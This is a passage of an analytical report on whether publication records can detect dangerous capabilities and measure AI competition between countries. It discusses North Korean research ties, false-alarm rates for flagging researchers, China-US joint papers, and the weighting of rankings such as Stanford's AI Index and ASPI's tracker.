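| Neighbouring fields are publishing as usual | 5% | 69% |
| Secrecy is normal in the field | 80% | 12% |

The last row is closest to commercial AI. Leading companies withhold methods to protect their products, so a lack of publications from one of them is weak evidence of anything dangerous. The evidence would be stronger if a university group that had published steadily on one subject stopped, while its members stayed in their posts and colleagues in other subjects kept publishing. A new secret laboratory staffed by recent graduates would leave no gap in the publication record.

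Gaps in a closed country's journals are even harder to interpret. *North Korea's Science and Technology Journals* (2022), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in the country, reports that Kim Il Sung University closed its general science journal at the end of 2017 and replaced it with separate journals for six areas, including physics and information science. None was for atomic science, which had been a major part of the old journal. The university might have lost interest in nuclear research or moved it out of sight, and the 40 journals available abroad are not enough to tell which. North Korea has a periodical called *Atomic Energy*, which is mentioned in a footnote in another journal but is not on the list for export.

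Censorship also hid the project's details better than its existence. Flyorov could infer from the silence that the Americans were building something, but he couldn't infer how. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and they kept the measurement secret. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative.

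### The argument for AI

Applying these methods to AI relies on four premises:

1. A dangerous AI capability requires expertise that few people have.
2. People with that expertise leave a public trace of it.
3. The trace appears early enough for someone to act on it.
4. Analysts can tell the trace from ordinary research.

An analyst needs all four to be true. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true in a given case, the argument would hold only 24% of the time.

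The assumption that scarce expertise limits proliferation is weakest for anyone content to use an existing model. A group could download an open-weight model and gain a dangerous capability without employing anyone who has published on AI.

Training a frontier model requires rare skills and many thousands of advanced chips, and the chips may be harder to get. A government that has chips and money can try to hire experts, but experts can't train the model without chips. Large chip purchases, new data centres and their demand for electricity are also more direct evidence of what an actor is about to build than publications are. Similarly, the IAEA's nuclear inspections focus mainly on nuclear material, and the agency reads scientific papers to support that work.

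Expertise is most likely to be the limiting factor between these extremes, for instance when a group has moderate computing power and wants to build a specialised system that nobody has released. Even then, the scarce expertise may be in a field other than AI. A group that wanted a model's help with a biological weapon might be short of people with laboratory experience in virology, and a list of AI authors would omit them.

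North Korea is a hard case for the premise that experts leave a public trace. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched Scopus for about 800 AI terms, taken from the country's national standards and the index of an AI textbook. It found 161 papers from 2017 to 2023, which ranked North Korea 145th out of 160 countries, close to Togo. China ranked first with about 860,000. The North Korean count leaves out domestic journals and may include papers that aren't about AI, because some search terms were common statistical methods, such as principal component analysis. 38 North also had to remove South Korean institutions that the data listed as North Korean.

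The search revealed more about North Korea's research partners than about its technical ability. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, and several of the most active Chinese universities were in the north-east, near the border. An analyst could reasonably ask those universities what their North Korean colleagues were learning. But 38 North warns that publication output need not be proportional to technical capability, so the country's low rank is only weak evidence that its capability is low.

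At the other end of the scale, no search of the literature would have revealed the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

Publication data is more timely for tracking people than for tracking capabilities. Many of DeepSeek's authors had published before they joined the company, although in 2023 an analyst would have had to pick them out from tens of thousands of other authors. Papers about a particular capability often appear too late, because peer review and publication can take longer than the 130 days DeepSeek needed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

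A paper published after a ban on cooperation can look like a violation even if the work was done earlier. In 2017, two North Korean researchers and colleagues at universities in China and the United States published a method for controlling electric motors with a neural network. The United Nations had banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, but 38 North notes that the project may have ended before then. The same four people had published on the subject in 2016 with funding from some of the same Chinese grants.

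The motor paper also shows how hard it is to tell dangerous research from ordinary research. Its intended application was industrial robots, but similar motors can drive machine tools, ships and drones. Researchers sometimes don't see how their own work could be used. In June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step in making plutonium from uranium because they had not connected their research with fission. Most AI methods are more general than these examples. A technique that helps a model find flaws in software is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them, and the paper describing it would be the same in either case.

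### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an analyst overcame these problems, built a good detector and applied it to, for example, the 48,500 authors in PNNL's machine-learning data. Suppose also that 50 of those authors are of real concern, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else.

| | Of concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 969 | 1,014 |
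| Not flagged | 5 | 47,481 | 47,486 |
| Total | 50 | 48,450 | 48,500 |

Only 45 of the 1,014 people the detector flagged, or about 4%, are of concern, and the rest have done nothing to deserve suspicion. The detector has still been useful, since a flagged person is 43 times as likely to be of concern as an author picked at random.

The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. For half the flagged people to be of concern, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,077 innocent authors. Nobody has shown that a method based on publications can achieve this. The number of people of concern is also a guess. If there were five instead of 50, fewer than 0.5% of those flagged would be of concern.

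A second source of evidence can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first source's errors. Suppose analysts check the 1,014 names against purchasing records, and this check also catches 90% of the people of concern and wrongly flags 2% of the others. About 60 names remain, of which about 40 are of concern, so the share of flagged names that are of concern rises from 4% to 68%. A second check that used the same affiliations and co-authors would add much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

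False alarms would affect some groups more than others. When a database merges Chinese researchers who share a name, it can wrongly link an innocent person to a military university. Korean names cause the opposite error. According to 38 North, the chemist Ri Sung Gi could appear as Ri Seung Ki, Lee Seung-ki, S. G. Ri or Li Syn Gi, among many other forms, so a search may miss much of his work. A detector that counted ties to China as a warning sign would also flag many researchers of Chinese origin just because they had written papers with former classmates.

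### Joint papers and research security

Research security officials, who try to stop foreign governments from exploiting their country's research, already use joint papers, usually to find collaborations of concern, which is simpler than estimating capability. Because the UN ban makes cooperation with North Korea a concern in itself, a recent joint paper is direct evidence of cooperation that needs explaining. *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (Pollack and LaFoy, 2018) examined such papers for possible military uses. NPR's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) presented this work as showing one way the country might have advanced despite the sanctions.

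Collaboration with China is legal in most fields, which makes counts of joint papers harder to interpret. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has published several counts of papers that acknowledged money or support from a US department and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), written with the House education committee, and *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) both concern the Defense Department. A December 2025 report concerns the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

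| Report | Period | Joint papers | With institutions tied to China's defence sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2024 | About ten years | About 8,800 | More than 2,000 |
| Defense Department, 2025 | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 1,400 | More than half |
| Energy Department, 2025 | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 4,300 | About half |

The first two rows imply that defence-funded joint papers fell from about 880 a year to 700, while the share involving China's defence sector roughly doubled. The share may have risen because researchers changed partners, or because the committee defined the defence sector more broadly in the later report. Distinguishing these explanations would require recounting the papers in both reports with the same list of institutions.

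These figures measure contact between American and Chinese researchers but don't measure harm. The count includes a paper even if only one of its 20 authors is Chinese, and an American author may acknowledge a grant that paid for none of the Chinese side's work. Every laboratory in China can read the finished paper, whether or not it has a Chinese co-author. Any extra loss comes from what the Chinese partners learned by working on it, which can't be determined from a count of papers, and the Americans may have learned as much in return.

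The committee can make its case without proving a loss, because a defence ministry can reasonably refuse to pay for work with a rival's weapons laboratories, just as it might refuse to buy parts from them. Joint papers are good evidence of whether researchers are following such a rule, but much weaker evidence that American money has given China a particular weapon.

Universities object that the work in question is open science. Under a US presidential directive of 1985, fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and should be controlled through classification where national security requires it. When the 2024 report appeared, the University of California, Berkeley told the Associated Press that its staff only did research whose results they published openly. The Georgia Institute of Technology said that its institute in Shenzhen taught students and had done no research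 and transferred no technology. Both universities still moved to end the Chinese partnerships that the report criticised.

Researchers' main objection is that people are suspected because of where they come from. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 45% of those who had previously won federal grants now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer, so the true figures could be lower. But Jia and colleagues found that American life scientists did less joint work after the government's investigations, which is evidence that behaviour changed as well as mood.

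An assessment should weigh these harms together with the false alarms. A programme that deters 1,000 harmless collaborations to prevent one serious transfer may be worthwhile for nuclear weapons design, but it is much harder to defend for research on language models whose weights anyone can download.

### Deciding where to look

It is easier to defend using publication records to choose where to look than using them to justify acting against someone. For most purposes, the unit of analysis should be the institution. Suppose the 50 people of concern work at ten of the 1,800 institutions in the machine-learning data. A detector with the same error rates as before would flag nine of those ten and 36 others, so 20% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 4% for individuals. Institutions are also easier to identify than people with common names, and an official can ask a university about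 its partners without putting one person's career at risk.

38 North suggests monitoring Chinese universities with known North Korean ties, some of which are already on a US trade blacklist because of their links to the Chinese military. It also encourages universities to set up their own compliance programmes. For AI, analysts could similarly monitor a laboratory that has begun to hire specialists, publish on a sensitive subject and buy large numbers of chips. Any one of these signs has many innocent explanations, and the chip purchases would matter more than the papers.

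An individual's publications can still provide a lead. 38 North began with a North Korean article on helicopter vibration that gave no information about its two authors. A footnote led to a 2016 paper that one of them, Kim Kyong Sol, had written at China's Harbin Institute of Technology. His Chinese co-author was an aerospace expert who had worked on military projects, and the two had applied for a patent on vibration dampers, a technology also relevant to missile launchers. An American specialist told the Wall Street Journal that Kim could apply what he had learned to missiles. This was speculation, and the papers alone could not settle it. Someone would have had to ask what the Harbin laboratory had taught him and what he worked on after he went home.

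## Use in assessing competition between countries and labs

Publication counts are currently a poor guide to which of the two largest competitors in AI builds more of the leading models. China publishes about 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States, but Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025 and China with 30.

### Counting notable models

The AI Index report of April 2026 gives 50 and 30, while Stanford HAI's website now gives 59 and 35, most likely because Epoch AI, which supplies the data, keeps adding models after their release. The report used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the year ended. The American share of the two countries' combined total hardly changed, from 62.5% to 62.8%, but the revision may have reversed the trend in the number of notable models. The report counted 95 for 2025, down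 from 98 for 2024. The website's figures include at least nine more models for 2025, which would put that year ahead of 2024 unless Epoch AI also added several for 2024.

People at Epoch AI choose the models by hand. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, they include technical advances, historically important models, highly cited models, and any that had over a million monthly users or cost over $1 million to develop. They find candidates in literature reviews, conference proceedings, highly cited papers and suggestions from individuals. Epoch AI's *AI Models* describes the list as non-exhaustive. Because a model can qualify through citations, the list is not fully independent of the research measures that analysts might test against it.

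The list also gives a minor release the same weight as a company's best model. In 2025 OpenAI had 19 notable models, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, but few people would conclude from these counts that Alibaba was ahead of Anthropic.

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author is affiliated there, so a model with 30 authors in California and one in Beijing counts once for the United States and once for China. If six of the 2025 models had authors in both countries, splitting the credit for those six equally would give the United States 47 and China 27, and the gap would still be 20. The rule matters more for smaller countries, where one or two authors on foreign teams can account for most of the national total. Epoch AI's own data, as shown in DataHub's copy, have a simpler field for the country where the developing organisation is based.

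### Papers from universities, models from companies

Companies produced 91.6% of the notable models of 2025 but 11.5% of AI papers in 2024, so a national paper count mostly measures work by institutions that don't build leading models.

Counting only company papers gives China a smaller lead than counting all papers, but still puts the wrong country first. Companies account for about 24% of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones. Multiplying these figures by each country's share of all papers gives Chinese companies about 1.8 times the output of American companies.

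Research measures are no better at identifying leading laboratories. Stanford HAI's chart of 15 organisations with papers among each year's 100 most cited does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which together released 26 notable models in 2025. Microsoft contributed to five of the 100 most cited papers of 2024 but is not among the 20 organisations listed for notable models.

The pattern across large regions is similar:

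| | Share of AI papers, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | Models per percentage point of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.3% | 50 | 6.9 |
| China | 17.8% | 30 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 2 | 0.2 |

India published slightly more papers than the United States, yet no Indian organisation is among the 20 on the list. South Korea had five notable models, more than all of Europe.

Counting only the most-cited papers fits better. The United States had 46 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 and China had 41, which puts the two countries in the right order. But with only two countries to rank, chance alone would produce the right order half the time.

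### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models are American. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Raschka puts the leading one about three months behind the best closed models.

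Which country leads depends on which kind of model matters to the person asking. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The American lead at the frontier may not matter much to a hospital or foreign government that wants a model it can run on its own computers.

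### Does talent or computing power decide?

One explanation of technological leadership is talent. Brookings argues that the core of the competition is the conditions that produce technical talent, rather than chips or subsidies, and cites DeepSeek as evidence. On this view, strong research is a leading indicator of strong models, so China's research lead should turn into a lead in models after some years.

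The alternative view is that computing power and a handful of companies decide the outcome. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI released 43 notable models in 2025, probably most of the American total. On this view, national paper counts do little to predict the outcome, because most of the papers' authors will never have access to enough chips to train a frontier model.

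| | Talent view predicts | Computing view predicts | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the strongest models | China, after a delay | United States | United States |
| China's share of the two countries' notable models | Rises | Stays low while China has less computing power | 20% in 2023, 37% in 2025 |
| Models from Europe and India | Many | Few | Few |
| China's lag behind the frontier | Shrinks | Persists or grows | A few months, with no clear trend |

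The 20% comes from counts published in 2024, which listed 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023. Later additions to the database may have changed those counts, so the rise is approximate.

The talent view is hard to reconcile with the timing of China's rise in AI research. China overtook the United States in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2016, by CSET's count, but a decade later the strongest models are still American. Supporters of the view can reply that ten years is too short, or that AI as a whole is the wrong field to examine. The United States held a narrow lead in influential research on natural language processing, the subject closest to language models, until the latest figures from the Australian institute ASPI. But unless supporters say how long the delay between leading in research and leading in models should be, no result could count against their view.

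The computing view, by contrast, predicts a larger American lead than the one that exists. Private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the United States as in China, yet China lags by only a few months. Private investment understates Chinese spending, because the state also invests through government guidance funds. Lynch cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, or $38 billion a year on average. Even if all of that had gone to AI, American spending would be nearly six times as high.

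DeepSeek fits parts of both explanations. Its team shows that China can train people to work at the frontier, but an analyst in 2023 could not have predicted from a national paper count that this company would succeed, or when. People also noticed DeepSeek because it succeeded, so a fair test would include the many countries and universities that publish heavily and have produced no comparable model.

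Both explanations could be right if a country needs talent and computing power together and the scarcer of the two limits what it can do. Suppose country A has enough experts for 100 large projects but enough chips for only 40, while country B has enough experts for 60 and enough chips for 90. A can run 40 projects and B can run 60. Training more experts would immediately let B run more projects, but not A. Research measures would then predict capability only in countries where experts are the scarce resource.

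An analyst could test whether research measures are leading indicators by using each country's papers and citations in one year to forecast its share of notable models three years later. The forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming that each country's share stays the same. Even with good data, this would be a weak test because the United States and China account for most notable models.

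### ASPI's tracker

Many policymakers see research data only as rankings. ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries in each of 74 technologies by how many of the most-cited 10% of papers they produced over five years. According to Coughter, ASPI uses highly cited papers because it considers them likely to lead to patents and breakthroughs.

The latest edition of the tracker appeared in March 2026. China leads in 69 technologies for 2021 to 2025, up from 66 for 2020 to 2024, according to *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist, the institute's commentary site. In 2003 to 2007, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies that ASPI then covered.

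A count of leads, such as 69 out of 74 technologies, gives every technology the same weight and ignores the size of each lead. The United States had led only narrowly in the three technologies where the lead changed, including natural language processing. The two periods share four years, so the change comes from replacing 2020 with 2025 and from any citations added since. Papers from 2025 had been out for 15 months at most, so their citation counts could still change a lot.

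ASPI also rates the risk that one country will gain a monopoly. The rating is high if the leading country publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. For example, if the leader has eight of those institutions and its nearest competitor publishes 15% of the highly cited papers, the leader gets a high rating with 46% of the papers but not with 44%. China now has a high rating in 41 technologies, including machine learning.

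"Monopoly" is a misleading word for a country's having most of the papers on machine learning, because anyone can usually read those papers, whereas a company with a monopoly on a chip can refuse to sell it. American companies make the strongest models in a field where China has the high rating.

ASPI can answer that its tracker measures research effort, which it takes as a sign of a country's future level, not its present one. This describes the data fairly, but the forecast needs separate evidence. Iran, for example, ranks above the United States in smart materials and biofuels, but an unusually large share of the citations to Iranian papers comes from Iran itself for a country of its size. A citation ranking may therefore exaggerate Iran's future strength.

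### How Stanford builds its index

Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a composite index, which combines many measures into one score. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe an edition with 36 countries and 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, economy and infrastructure. They first convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

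score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They then take a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median.

The conversion makes every score depend on the leader's total. In 2023 the United States had 61 notable models and China had 15. If the lowest country had none, China scored 25. If the United States had produced 122, China would have scored 12 with the same 15 models.

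Multiplying an indicator's weight within its pillar by the weight of the pillar gives its share of the whole index:

| Indicator | Share of the index |
|---|---|
| AI papers and citations (four indicators) | 11.8% |
| Supercomputers and their computing capacity (two indicators) | 8.8% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
| Private investment | 3.6% |

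A country's internet speed therefore counts as much as its notable models, and a published strategy counts for more. Some of these weights reflect the quality of the data more than the importance of the subject. For example, Fattorini and colleagues gave education a low weight partly because their data cover only degree programmes in English. When a country has no figure for an indicator, they use the median of the other countries.

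For 2023 the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and Britain 27.21. Adjusting the indicators for population put Luxembourg first.

### Reversing a ranking by changing the weights

A small index for the United States and China shows how much the weights can matter. It uses four indicators: papers and patents for 2024, and models and private investment for 2025. The scores follow Stanford's formula, on the assumption that the lowest country in the world is at zero.

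| Indicator | US score | China score | Research-heavy weight | Production-heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 41 | 100 | 40% | 10% |
| AI patents granted | 16 | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Notable models | 100 | 60 | 20% | 40% |
| Private investment | 100 | 4 | 10% | 40% |
| **US total** | | | **51** | **86** |
| **China total** | | | **82** | **46** |

China leads the United States by 31 points under one set of weights and trails by 40 under the other. With equal weights, China scores 66 and the United States 64. Someone who thinks the index should predict scientific influence could defend the research-heavy weights, while someone who wants to know who can train the next frontier model could defend the others.

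Some rankings are less fragile. Stanford HAI also publishes three sub-indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement. The United States came first in all three for 2023, so no weighting of them could put China ahead. The order below the top two is much less secure. Britain was only 1.67 points above India, and education makes up 5.7% of the index. If Britain scored more than 29 points above India on education, dropping that pillar would put India ahead.

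Changing an index's indicators can also change countries' ranks for earlier years. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and revised its indicators. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* reported that India had risen from seventh in 2023 to third in 2024, and Britain from sixth to fifth. But the tool's previous edition had ranked India fourth and Britain third for 2023. Measured against those ranks, India rose one place and Britain fell two.

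### Rankings and talk of a race

News reports often drop the qualifications that come with a ranking. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* presented Stanford's measure of "vibrancy", which includes social media posts and laws, as a country's place in a "global AI race". Institutions that produce the rankings use similar language. Lynch's summary for Stanford HAI uses the heading "The Lead Evaporates", partly because the American lead in model performance was 2.7% in March 2026. Companies have since replaced the leading models, so that figure doesn't describe the present gap.

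Talk of a race can affect policy by making delay look dangerous. The Strategist warns that Western countries are running out of time to reverse China's gains, and draws conclusions about research spending and Australia's negotiations to join the European Union's research programme. Brookings responds to the same competition by recommending changes to American mathematics teaching. These recommendations show how people use the numbers, but they don't show that any government changed policy because of them. A country of Australia's size may also have good reason to form research alliances wherever it ranks.

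A ranking can also reward governments for the wrong things. Fattorini and colleagues suggest that countries can improve their standing through active policies. Under the 2024 weights, a country with no national AI strategy could gain 4.4 points by publishing one, even if its laboratories became no more capable. That is almost half the gap between Britain, in third place, and Singapore, in tenth.

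Stanford HAI's main reply to critics is that users can change the tool's weights. *Global AI Power Rankings* says this distinguishes the tool from other national indices. Fattorini and colleagues also advise readers not to make much of small differences below the top few places, and plan to average scores over several years. An earlier description of the tool, apparently preserved on a web page called *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, went further, calling single rankings "notoriously tricky" and leaving readers to choose their own settings.

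Adjustable weights help careful analysts, but most people will only see the default ranking in a headline. Stanford HAI could publish each country's range of ranks under many reasonable sets of weights. In the four-indicator example, the United States and China would each range from first to second, so headline writers would have to explain that the order depends on the weights.
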